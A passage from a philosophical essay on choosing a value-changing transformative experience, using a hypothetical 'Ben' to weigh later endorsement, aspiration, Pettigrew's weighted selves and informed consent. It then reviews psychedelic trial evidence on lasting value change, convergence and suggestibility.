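Later endorsement, the person's approval after the change, has the advantage that the person now knows what the new life is like. But the change itself may have produced the approval. Paul thinks it suspect to rely only on what people who have become vampires say, since their preferences are now those of vampires. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, adds that even a regret rate of zero among vampires would be less reassuring than it sounds. A human still has to decide whether to become someone with a vampire's values.

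Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how far future approval can guide a choice. In her first example, where the reasoning seems to work, she is deciding whether to write a paper or go to a film, realises that tomorrow she will be glad to have written, and concludes that she should write. She then applies the same reasoning to parents whose deaf baby could have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, they will come to love the particular deaf adult their child becomes and will be glad that they refused, but it doesn't seem to follow that they should refuse. Nor should a fourteen-year-old have a baby now because she would love it and be glad that it existed.

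Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness is unreasonable, such as when a drug makes people happy with choices that harm them, or when misleading evidence convinces an explorer that she has made a great discovery. The parents, by contrast, would fully understand their situation. But they would also be glad if they chose the implant. By the same reasoning, they should both choose it and refuse it, so the reasoning must be flawed.

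One likely reason is that people grow attached to what they have. In her later paper, Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. A parent can reasonably feel this gladness even if they would have done better to wait. Ben may be in a similar position if he has grown fond of his month in the hut and mistakes that fondness for a discovery about wetlands.

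Harman also states a principle that might lie behind the reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes both that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to evaluate them. Ben can't use this principle to settle whether his change was a good one, because people who disagree about the change will also disagree about whether his time alone in the hut left him better or worse placed to evaluate wetlands.

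The later self may also know less than it seems to. Mill wanted judges acquainted with both sides, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether transformative experiences also destroy knowledge, by cutting people off from what their lives were like before. Strohmaier and Messerli note that mothers remember that childbirth hurt but often can't remember how the pain felt. If old values fade in the same way, the converted Ben is comparing his current life with one he only partly remembers.

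Dementia is a hard case for anyone who always sides with the later self. Suppose a woman leaves instructions refusing treatment if she becomes demented, but once demented she seems content and wants to go on living. She is no longer legally competent to change her instructions, so someone else has to decide whether to follow them. Nobody manipulated her into her contentment. Letting it automatically override the instructions would make them pointless, but giving it no weight would in effect let one person bind another.

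Policymakers who defer to people's own later judgements do so out of a liberal respect for choosers. Paul and Sunstein think deferring to these judgements can leave a life-changing choice undecided, and suggest that some measure of welfare might decide it. They admit that there are serious questions about whether the two lives can be measured on a common scale.

Someone might therefore require that a person approve of the change both before and after it. This would rule out the drugged meal but not the grass-counting pill. A bored man could want to take the pill and be glad afterwards that he had, even though it would teach him nothing about grass.

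### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard doubts that people usually leap from one set of values to another. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a person can aspire to a value she only partly grasps. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what she is supposed to appreciate. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, provisional reasons directed at a good she expects to understand better later. Callard thinks much of parenthood works like this too. Prospective parents often spend years thinking and learning about it, and the decision to go ahead is one step in a longer change.

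Ben could go to the hut in this spirit. He doesn't care about the wetland for its own sake, but he respects Anna, suspects that she sees something in it, and wants to find out whether he can see it too. This gives him a reason to go before he shares her values, and as the weeks pass he can check whether what he is finding resembles what he was looking for. Paul's appeal to discovery offers no such check. As Callard points out, a person who values revelation for its own sake has no way to prefer one revelation to another, while an aspirant is after something in particular.

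Many changes of value don't fit this pattern. The drugged Ben aspired to nothing, and neither do most people whose values change because of a war or a bereavement. People can also aspire to bad values. A recruit to a criminal gang may work patiently at becoming ruthless, with only a beginner's dim grasp of what he is aiming at. Nor does gradual change guarantee that people end up where they would have wanted to go. A couple may go from a smile to coffee to dinner, with no single step transforming either of them, and decades later have lives that neither could have imagined. An accountant can drift into fraud through similarly small steps.

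### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that when earlier and later selves disagree, both should count. He treats ignorance of the future as ordinary uncertainty. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, 40 per cent of parents give having children a utility of 2 and the other 60 per cent give it 4. Someone who resembles them can use an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This requires relying on testimony in a way that Paul rejects.

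Pettigrew deals with disagreement between selves by taking a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Ben's staying as he is would be worth 6 to both his present self and his later self, while changing would be worth 2 to his present self and 9 to the changed self. If the later self has weight w, the present self has weight 1 − w. Staying scores 6 whatever w is. Changing scores 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w, which is more than 6 only if w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, changing scores 5.5, so Ben should stay as he is.

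The answer therefore depends on how much weight each self gets, and it is hard to say what should determine that. Following Parfit, Pettigrew is inclined to give more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared memories and values. If Ben does this, his changed self can't get the 4/7 of the weight it needs to prevail. It can't be more closely connected to the present Ben than he is to himself, so it gets at most half. More generally, the more an experience would transform someone, the less the transformed person's opinion would count.

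Ben can get the opposite answer by treating each year of his life as a separate self and giving each self equal weight. Two years after the change are then enough to give the later selves 2/3 of the total weight, which favors changing. Pettigrew also considers giving more weight to morally better options. That may be sensible for someone choosing a career, but using it to settle whether Ben's new values are an improvement assumes the answer.

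The calculation also assumes that 9 means the same to both selves. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes how Pettigrew obtains such numbers. On a scale where a person's best outcome is 10 and the worst is 0, a third outcome has a utility of 7.5 if the person considers it exactly as good as a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst. This method compares one person's outcomes with each other, but it doesn't establish whether one person's 10 is as good as another's. Suppose the changed Ben has merely become more effusive, so that his 9 is equivalent to 7 on the old scale. Changing then scores 2 + 5w, and the later self needs more than 4/5 of the weight.

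Pettigrew proposes ways to match the scales, and argues that a person's own selves are easier to compare than strangers are. That is probably right for Ben this year and Ben next year, but it is least convincing for selves before and after a radical change, where the method is most needed. Randell raises another problem with the gambles. Part of the value of climbing a mountain lies in the risk, and Randell thinks the same is true of many transformative experiences. If so, nobody can say what such an experience would be worth if it were certain, because without the risk it would be a different experience.

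### Consenting to an unforeseeable change

Researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science names psychedelic sessions as an exception. Some participants report lasting changes in their values. Clinicians who offer these sessions as treatment need the patient's informed consent, but Jacobs argues that patients can give it only partially.

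On this account informed consent has two functions. It authorises the treatment, so that the doctor doesn't violate the patient's rights, and it helps the patient choose what fits their values. The second function fails, for example, if a woman who badly wants children unwittingly accepts a treatment that will probably make her sterile. Jacobs thinks that patients can validly authorise psychedelic therapy but can't judge whether it fits their values, because they don't know what the session will be like and it may change the values they are using to judge it.

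Authorisation requires less understanding than judging fit. Someone can pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, on the promise of a surprise if it lands on 1. The bet is probably foolish, but it is the gambler's own decision. Medicine demands more understanding, and Jacobs thinks that well-prepared patients can have enough. Judging fit is harder, as a trial of psilocybin for smokers suggests. The participants smoked 18 cigarettes a day on average and had typically tried to quit seven times, yet many of those who succeeded later described quitting as one of the least important effects.

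Dominic Sisti and William Smith argue that people consent to many things they can't fully imagine, such as marriage or a new job. Jacobs replies that a spouse isn't a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable client. Smith and Paul Appelbaum recommend that patients talk to people who have already had the treatment. Jacobs agrees, but compares these conversations to asking a Carthusian monk what a lifetime of near-total silence is like.

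Jacobs doesn't conclude from this that the therapy is wrong. If fully informed consent is impossible, doctors can't have a duty to obtain it, and they already treat unconscious patients without it in emergencies. Jacobs thinks doctors should warn patients plainly that the session may be among the most meaningful events of their lives, that not everyone finds it good, and that the illness they came with may later seem unimportant.

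Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that many patients already know what it is like to stay as they are. The argument builds on McKinnon's discussion of gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they don't transition, so they can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like. Similarly, a severely depressed patient knows that she doesn't want to stay as she is. To choose treatment rationally, she also needs rough estimates of the chances of benefit and harm. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57 per cent of patients responded to psychedelic treatment, and reviews that found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drugs. The treatment works by changing her outlook, and she can want the change for that reason.

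Villiger limits this reply to the kinds of patient who have taken part in the trials, which were small and closely supervised and excluded people with psychotic disorders. The reply also doesn't fit most smokers, since few find their lives as smokers unbearable. Villiger suggests that they try other treatments first.

The reply also covers only the change that the patient wants. Jacobs mentions lasting conversions to vegetarianism after treatment, and a depressed butcher can want to recover without wanting to become a vegetarian. Ben isn't ill, so when he agrees to his guided session he needs a reason other than escaping misery, such as curiosity about who he might become.

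## What psychedelic trials show about lasting changes in values

Before he agrees to a guided session, Ben could look at how psilocybin has affected the values of other healthy people. In the most informative recent trial, at King's College London, researchers randomly assigned 89 healthy adults to a single dose of 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg, or a placebo, and followed them for 85 days. COMPASS Pathways, which makes the formulation they used, paid for the trial. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, later analysed what the volunteers reported about their values.

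### What the volunteers reported

On days 8 and 85 the volunteers filled in the Life Changes Inventory, a 50-item questionnaire that researchers mostly use with people who have had near-death experiences. For each item they rated how much they had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The table shows how far each psilocybin group's average differed from the placebo group's on day 85, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no difference.

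| Day 85, difference from placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change (all 50 items) | 0.39 (0.21 to 0.57) | 0.37 (0.19 to 0.55) |
| Appreciation of life | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.90) | 0.52 (0.24 to 0.80) |
| Self-acceptance | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Concern for others | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.64) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Quest for meaning | 0.39 (0.11 to 0.66) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.63) |
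| Spirituality | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.65) |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 (−0.44 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) |
| Appreciation of death | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.40) | 0.22 (−0.01 to 0.45) |
| Social and planetary values | 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.32) | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.32) |
| Religiousness | −0.04 (−0.25 to 0.17) | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |

These differences are modest. An average of 0.38 would result if the drug moved 38 people in 100 up by one step and had no effect on the rest, or if it moved everybody up by a bit more than a third of a step. Some of the items also aren't about values in this report's sense. Concern for others is a standard by which people rank outcomes, but self-acceptance is closer to a way of feeling about oneself.

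The subscale for social and planetary values is the closest to Ben's question. On day 8 the 25 mg group scored slightly higher on it than placebo, by 0.17, but by day 85 neither group clearly differed from placebo. The volunteers also took a standard test of five personality traits before the session and on days 8 and 85, and Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found no difference among the groups, including placebo, on any trait.

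### Why these ratings are hard to interpret

The volunteers never rated their values before the session, so their scores on the inventory depend on how well they remembered what they used to care about. They were recalling this nearly three months after an experience that many of them presumably found extraordinary.

The same volunteers did answer some related questions both before and after. These measured empathy, social responsibility and social value orientation (roughly, how much weight people give to others' interests when dividing things up). The main report of the trial, *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022), found no clinically relevant differences between the groups. So people who said they had become more concerned for others didn't score noticeably higher on empathy than the placebo group.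 The trial was too small to rule out slight differences, but Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues themselves treat the mismatch as a reason to doubt that the inventory measures change accurately.

Another problem is functional unblinding, in which a placebo control fails because people can tell from the effects what they have taken. The placebo capsules contained only starch, and even 10 mg of psilocybin has pronounced effects. Also, 33 of the 89 volunteers had used psilocybin before, including half of the 10 mg group, so they knew what to expect. Volunteers who have heard that psilocybin makes people kinder may report becoming kinder because they can tell they have taken it, and those who can tell they took the placebo have no such reason.

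Expectation of this kind could have affected every questionnaire in the trial, yet the personality and empathy tests showed no difference. That may be because participants describe what they are like now on those tests, whereas on the inventory they report directly whether they have changed. Alternatively, some values may have shifted without affecting personality or empathy. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right.

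Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest that future trials replace the starch with another psychoactive drug or a very low dose of psilocybin. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore had already tried both.

### The Johns Hopkins studies

In a 2006 study, the Johns Hopkins group gave 36 volunteers psilocybin and, in a separate session, methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. According to the review *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin*, two months later both the volunteers and other people who rated them described positive changes in the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour. The volunteers still reported such changes after 14 months.

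These volunteers were unusual, however, because all of them took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half of them daily. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* adds that the researchers spent eight hours preparing each volunteer and told them that the session could increase their awareness and insight. Methylphenidate may have made it harder for volunteers to guess which drug they had received, but it could not remove the hopes that the researchers had encouraged.

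The group's best-known finding concerns openness, the personality trait that includes imagination and interest in new ideas. *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin* (2011) reported that openness rose after a high dose and, among volunteers who had a mystical-type experience, was still higher more than a year later. This surprised psychologists because personality usually changes little after age 30. But studies have not found this effect consistently. The review *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* contrasts this study of 52 people with a smaller controlled one, in which 16 people showed no change in personality after a year. The King's trial didn't reproduce the rise either, perhaps because so many of its volunteers had used psilocybin before.

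Depressed patients become more open after taking psilocybin, but the drug may not be the reason. The review *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Openness rose by 0.23 with psilocybin and by 0.28 with escitalopram. Patients may become more open as they recover.

The strongest evidence for a lasting change comes from a later Johns Hopkins trial, *Psilocybin-occasioned mystical-type experience in combination with meditation and other spiritual practices* (2018). Seventy-five volunteers began a programme of meditation and other spiritual practices and took psilocybin twice during it. One group of 25 received a very low dose both times (1 mg per 70 kg of body weight) and the usual support with their practice. Another received 20 mg and then 30 mg per 70 kg with the same support,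 and a third received these high doses with extra support. Six months after the start, both high-dose groups had changed more than the low-dose group on measures of gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to others, purpose in life and religious faith. Observers from the volunteers' communities also rated the high-dose groups more favourably.

This design avoids the main weakness of the King's inventory, because the researchers tracked the measures over time instead of asking people to remember how they used to be. The observers' ratings also make it less likely that only the volunteers' descriptions of themselves changed. But the volunteers could probably tell 30 mg from 1 mg. They had also chosen to take up a spiritual practice, so the drug may have helped them change in a direction they already favoured. This differs from changing the mind of someone like Ben, who sees no merit in Anna's view.

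### Authoritarian attitudes

People have associated psychedelics with rebellion since the 1960s, and an early study seemed to support this association. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018), in *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, gave psilocybin to seven men with treatment-resistant depression. The men rated five political statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more authoritarian answers. Their average score fell from 2.89 to 2.43 a week after the second dose, and was 2.27 after 7 to 12 months. Scores hardly changed among seven healthy people who did not take the drug. The patients also reported feeling more connected to nature.

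The study had only seven patients, and everyone involved knew who had taken the drug. Lyons and Carhart-Harris also used one-tailed tests, which look for change only in the expected direction. The fall after a week gave p = 0.039, but the usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The later fall was above that limit even on the one-tailed test. The men's depression also lifted considerably in the same week, so their political views may have softened because they felt better.

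Both researchers are among the authors of a much larger follow-up. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, used the same five statements, one of which is "Schools should teach children to obey authority", in three groups:

- Among people who planned to take a psychedelic on their own initiative, the average was 1.87 beforehand and 1.79 four weeks afterwards. Of the 629 who completed the first survey, 180 completed the last.
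- In 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic, it was 2.09 before a 25 mg dose of psilocybin and 1.96 four weeks after it.
- In the trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, it went from 2.24 to 2.21 in the 30 patients on psilocybin, and from 2.18 to 2.12 in the 29 on escitalopram.

None of these changes was statistically significant. Simonsson and colleagues point out a possible floor effect, since all three groups started lower than the seven men, and people who already reject authoritarian statements can't move much further. This is a serious concern for the first group, but less so for the depressed patients, whose average was more than a point above the bottom of the scale. The published figures for these patients' individual changes imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change of about −0.19 to 0.13, so an average fall of 0.46, like the one in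 the first study, is very unlikely in similar patients. A smaller effect is still possible, as is an effect on people who start out strongly authoritarian, whom none of these studies recruited.

### Beliefs about mind and matter

Psychedelics might also alter what people believe about the nature of reality. These beliefs can change what a person's values imply, even though they aren't values themselves. Ben thinks the wetland is worth protecting only if it benefits somebody. If he came to believe that frogs and dragonflies are conscious, he might conclude that it benefits them and change his vote, even though his values stayed the same.

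Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony. They combined nine statements into a score for beliefs that go beyond the physical world, such as that people can visit another realm. Among the 122 people in the main comparison, the average score was 0.33 standard deviations higher after four weeks than before the ceremony, and 0.46 higher after six months. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.) The increase after six months was larger among first-time users, at 0.73. In the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram, patients who took psilocybin shifted in the same direction, but the difference between the two drugs was significant only on a one-tailed test.

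Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) found almost none of this in a later survey, *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*. They followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin, and didn't mention beliefs when recruiting them. The share who called themselves non-believers was 24.4 per cent before the experience and 25.4 per cent two to three months afterwards, while the share of believers went from 46.1 to 46.6 per cent. Agreement with materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, barely changed.

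The difference may be partly due to who took part. Only about one in seven people in Nayak's survey were taking a psychedelic for the first time, and very few took it in a ceremony. In an exploratory analysis, first-time users became less materialist, as in Timmermann's survey, but not more religious. Neither survey had a control group, and most people who signed up for Nayak's dropped out before the end. Cheung and Yaden (2024) accept in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* that such beliefs can change but say that the changes are often small, which seems a fair reading of the two surveys together.

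One belief did change, about which living things are conscious. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that some insects are capable of conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement that plants are capable of it rose from 0.64 to 0.95. A change like this could affect how people vote on wetlands.

Nayak and Griffiths's (2022) survey also helps in judging the King's trial, because it shows how misleading memory may be. In *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, they asked 1,606 people to recall what they believed before and after a psychedelic experience that they said had changed their beliefs. By the respondents' own account, the share who attributed consciousness to insects rose from 33 to 57 per cent. In another survey that relied on memory, the share of non-believers fell from 36 to 13 per cent.

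Nayak and colleagues compared remembered ratings of consciousness with ratings that people gave at the time. The "after" ratings were similar, but the remembered "before" ratings were lower. People may have underestimated how much of their present outlook they already held, or those who started with low ratings may have been more likely to answer a survey about changed beliefs. If faulty memory explains the difference, the King's volunteers may also have forgotten how much they used to care about others.

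### Changes that fade

Even a real change in ratings may not last long enough to count as a change in values. *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA* (Calder, Diehl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who planned to take a psychedelic or MDMA (ecstasy) on their own initiative. Beforehand, participants rated the importance of twelve values from 1 to 10, without knowing that the study was about values. A week after the experience, the 74 remaining participants rated spirituality about 1 point higher, family 0.8 higher, community life 0.7 higher and intimate relationships 0.6 higher. Four weeks after the experience, 58 participants remained, and only family was still rated clearly above its starting level. The importance of environmental issues didn't change at either point.

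These participants had used such drugs a median of 12 times before, so they may have had less left to discover than Ben would. The study also had no control group. Still, its results give reason not to rely on surveys taken in the first few days. *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, a placebo-controlled study of healthy volunteers, reports that 13 of 39 people ranked the psilocybin experience among the five most meaningful of their lives. A person could rank an experience that highly without reordering their values much.

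### A shifted average is not agreement

Nearly all these results are averages, which can't show whether people's values converged. Convergence would appear as a fall in the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores. The average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen people is twice the square of the standard deviation, so the two fall together.

The Life Changes Inventory can't detect convergence because it records how much people's values changed but not where they started. If Ben reported a change of +2 in his concern for others and Anna reported 0, Ben might have moved closer to Anna or overtaken her.

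Studies that used the same scale before and after allow a better comparison. The table compares changes in the average with changes in the spread.

| Group and question | Average, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian attitudes (1 to 5) | | |
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 2.24, 2.21 | 0.86, 0.76 |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 2.18, 2.12 | 0.69, 0.70 |
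| Healthy volunteers, 1 mg psilocybin | 2.11, 2.09 | 0.66, 0.58 |
| The same volunteers, 25 mg psilocybin | 2.09, 1.96 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| Beliefs of people using psilocybin (−3 to 3) | | |
| Some insects are conscious | 0.85, 1.38 | 1.60, 1.45 |
| Natural objects such as rocks are conscious | −1.19, −0.90 | 1.76, 1.86 |
| Materialism is true | −1.07, −1.05 | 1.83, 1.90 |

The results for the depressed patients don't establish convergence. Their average hardly moved, while the spread fell from 0.86 to 0.76 with psilocybin and stayed about the same with escitalopram. Simonsson and colleagues didn't test this difference between the groups. A rough check of the fall in the psilocybin group, based on their figures (the Pitman–Morgan test for paired variances), gives a p-value of about 0.2. Even after treatment, the patients on psilocybin disagreed more than those on escitalopram.

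Such figures can easily mislead. Among the healthy volunteers, the spread fell after 1 mg, a dose too small to cause a psychedelic experience, and rose slightly after 25 mg. Both changes are probably noise, but anyone who counts the depressed patients' results as evidence for convergence would have to count the volunteers' results as evidence against it.

The ends of a scale can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Answers about insects drew closer together as the average moved towards the top of the scale, while answers about rocks spread out as the average rose from near the bottom. When many people give the highest possible answer, the scale can't register the differences between them. Two people who strongly agree that insects are conscious may still disagree about whether it is wrong to swat one.

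### People at the extremes

Calder's survey contains another hint of convergence. For all twelve values, people who had rated a value lower beforehand tended to raise it more, which should narrow the gap between them and those who had rated it higher. But Calder and colleagues warn that their findings may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the next time.

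Suppose that people rate the importance of family twice, a month apart, with the same average and spread both times and a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of ratings. People who scored 3 points below the average the first time will score, on average, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points below it the second time, so they will appear to have risen by 0.9. People who scored 3 points above the average will appear to have fallen by the same amount. Yet the group disagrees as much as before, because other people have moved out from the middle to replace them. A low starting score can therefore predict a rise even without convergence.

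Timmermann and colleagues looked at where people with different starting views ended up. Many firm materialists moved to dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate, or to having no clear preference. About 37 per cent of firm dualists also lost their clear preference. Many people who had been uncommitted on panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, came to believe it. Views therefore softened on one question and firmed up on the other after the same experiences. The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of this change would have happened anyway.

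Averages can also hide differences between groups. The review *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* describes a survey of 2,833 psilocybin users whose spiritual well-being improved at first. Two to three months later, the improvement had lasted among white participants but weakened among participants of colour. Although spiritual well-being isn't a value, the same could happen with values, with two groups moving apart while the overall average rose.

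### What a test of convergence would measure

A proper test would begin with people who disagree. Most participants so far have been educated white people, many of them already interested in psychedelics or spirituality, and they were not very authoritarian to begin with. For a question like the council's, researchers could recruit some people who think that nature matters only for its benefits to others, and some who think that it matters in itself. They would select these people with one questionnaire and record their starting positions with another. If they used the same questionnaire results for both, regression to the mean would make the two groups appear to move closer together even if the drug had no effect.

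The researchers would then randomly assign people from both camps to a full dose or a comparison drug with noticeable effects, and ask afterwards which they thought they had received. They would measure the same values before the session, soon after it and at least several months later, on scales that leave room for scores to rise or fall. They should also include choices that require a trade-off, such as dividing real money between a nature reserve and a local clinic, since people may agree more readily when answering a questionnaire than when allocating money.

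The main outcome would be the difference between the two arms in how much the spread changed. The researchers should also report the gap between the camps and how far each camp moved. The gap closes equally whether Ben's side moves all the way to Anna's or both sides meet in the middle, but these results would suggest very different effects of the drug. The researchers would also need to check whether the direction of movement depended on the setting and the guides.

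Such a trial would have to be large, because researchers need many more people to measure a spread accurately than an average. If the true standard deviations after treatment were 0.76 in one arm and 0.86 in the other, the trial would need roughly 500 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from the final scores alone. Using the starting scores as well might cut that number by about half. The King's trial had about 30 people in each arm.

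## Insight or suggestion in psychedelic value change

If Ben's camp moved towards Anna's in such a trial, researchers would still have to explain why. Psilocybin might have helped people see a value they had overlooked, or it might have made them unusually responsive to their guides, the music and what they had read beforehand.

### Kähönen's case for insight

In *Psychedelic unselfing*, Kähönen (2023) develops the first explanation from an idea of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Murdoch thought that anxious self-preoccupation hides much of the world from us, and she called the escape from it "unselfing". In her example, someone is looking out of a window, brooding over an insult to her prestige, when she sees a kestrel hovering. For a moment she is aware of nothing but the kestrel. When she thinks of the insult again, it seems less important.

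Kähönen's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Strong self-concern distorts people's sense of what matters, because whatever affects them stands out and the rest fades.
2. Psychedelics can weaken self-concern for some hours.
3. During that time people attend more to other people, nature and art, and can recognise value that was there all along.
4. If this recognition changes their values, they have changed them for a good reason.

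Kähönen intends the argument to give such changes only an initial justification, and doesn't think every session works this way. Someone might lose their self-concern without noticing anything else, or might notice something and forget it within a month.

In support, Kähönen reviews 15 studies, most of which report changes towards valuing other people or nature. Seven of them found a statistical link between the change and experiences such as awe or ego dissolution (a temporary loss of the ordinary sense of self). But Kähönen acknowledges that most studies on the subject are small or correlational. The link is also ambiguous, because people whose sense of self dissolves have probably had a stronger drug effect, which might make them more suggestible too.

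### Does less self-concern mean better judgement?

The first step is plausible, since most people have sometimes been too worried about themselves to notice anything else. But removing one bias improves a judgement only if nothing else distorts it. Suppose the wetland deserves a 5 on the ten-point scale and self-absorption keeps Ben's rating at 2. A drug that only removed the self-absorption would bring his rating to 5. But psychedelics also tend to make things feel more meaningful, which Kähönen treats as a separate way they may change values. If this added sense of meaning raises Ben's rating to 9, he ends up further from the correct rating than he started.

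Ben's original view wasn't selfish, since he would have counted a benefit to anybody. With less self-concern he might care more about the farmers who need the land. Kähönen distinguishes attention that opens towards other people from attention that opens towards nature or the cosmos, but unselfing doesn't determine which should prevail when they conflict, or how much self-concern is right. Kähönen accepts that people can have too little self-concern, and a woman who has given up everything for her relatives may already underrate herself.

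Murdoch's example raises another difficulty, because the woman in it is looking at a real kestrel. In most psychedelic trials, by contrast, participants lie in a comfortable room with eyeshades and headphones, according to *A scoping review of mystical-type experiences and mood symptom outcomes*. If Ben visited the wetland the week after his session, he might pay it better attention than before. The session would then have prepared him for an insight he got from the wetland.

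A person can also feel at one with nature and remain self-centred. In *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, Pace and Devenot (2021) discuss Marti Kheel's analysis of three environmental thinkers who described hunting as a kind of union with the natural world. Kheel argued that these men cared more about the feeling of union than about the animal they killed. Similarly, Ben could come to regard the wetland as part of himself and assume that it wants whatever he wants.

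### How loosened beliefs could move in any direction

The case for suggestion starts from the REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics") hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the brain interprets new information using its existing expectations, and psychedelics temporarily reduce how much weight it gives them.

A weighted average shows what this would mean for Ben. Suppose his rating of 2 has a weight of 9, and something in the session that favours a rating of 10 has a weight of 1. His new rating is (9 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 2.8, so he hardly moves. If the drug cuts the weight of his old view to 1, the same influence takes him to (2 + 10) / 2 = 6. The formula is the same whether the influence is a memory of a real marsh or a remark by the guide. An influence that favoured 0 would take him to 1. Loosening therefore makes people easier to move without determining where they go. (The hypothesis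 concerns beliefs, and applying it to values is a further step.)

In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) tested part of this. Eleven healthy volunteers rated their confidence in beliefs about themselves and others before and after taking 25 mg of psilocybin. Their average confidence in negative beliefs about themselves fell from 72 to 57 after four hours, though with so few people this could be chance. Four weeks later it was 50, a statistically significant fall. Over the same period, their confidence in positive beliefs about themselves fell from 84 to 76, then rose to 89. The volunteers' beliefs therefore settled in a more flattering direction rather than simply staying loose, and Zeifman and colleagues think the comfortable, supportive surroundings probably contributed.

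Researchers call such influences "set and setting". Set is the person's state of mind, including their hopes and expectations, and setting is the physical and social surroundings. Pace and Devenot quote a preprint by McGovern and colleagues, who think that if psychedelics change beliefs, they do so largely through the experimenters' suggestions and the person's existing psychology.

Some direct evidence indicates that psychedelics make people more suggestible. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues gave ten people LSD on one occasion and a placebo on another. Near the peak of the effects, they asked the volunteers to imagine, for example, that an outstretched arm was getting heavier or that they were drinking cool water. The volunteers rated these sensations as more intense on LSD (p = 0.018). A separate test of mental imagery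 showed no significant difference (p = 0.11). The study was small, and responding to a suggested sensation is very different from adopting someone else's view of nature.

*Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* later reported that, in the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram, patients who had scored higher for suggestibility beforehand improved more on psilocybin. Each standard deviation of suggestibility was associated with about 3.5 points of extra improvement on a depression scale. Patients on escitalopram showed no such pattern. How much patients expected psilocybin to help did not predict how much they improved, so suggestibility may affect the response even when expectations don't.

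### A diagnosis that Adrien checked for himself

In *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, the anthropologist Dupuis (2021) shows how a setting can pass on a belief. Dupuis did 18 months of fieldwork in Peru, mostly at Takiwasi, a centre that combines Catholic exorcism prayers with ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink. The staff teach that demonic beings can "infest" people and make them ill.

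A young Frenchman whom Dupuis calls Adrien felt cold, thirsty and frightened during his first ritual, and at one point the man leading it looked diabolical to him. The next day, in front of the group, the leader attributed the cold, thirst and fear to a parasitic entity. Adrien told Dupuis that this might be paranoia or a way of making money, but he didn't rule out the diagnosis. The leader invited him to see for himself at the next ritual. There Adrien had a vision of faces he had first seen years earlier on magic mushrooms, and felt he was expelling spirits. By the end of the two weeks he accepted the diagnosis and asked Dupuis to forget his earlier doubts, which he now blamed on his demons.

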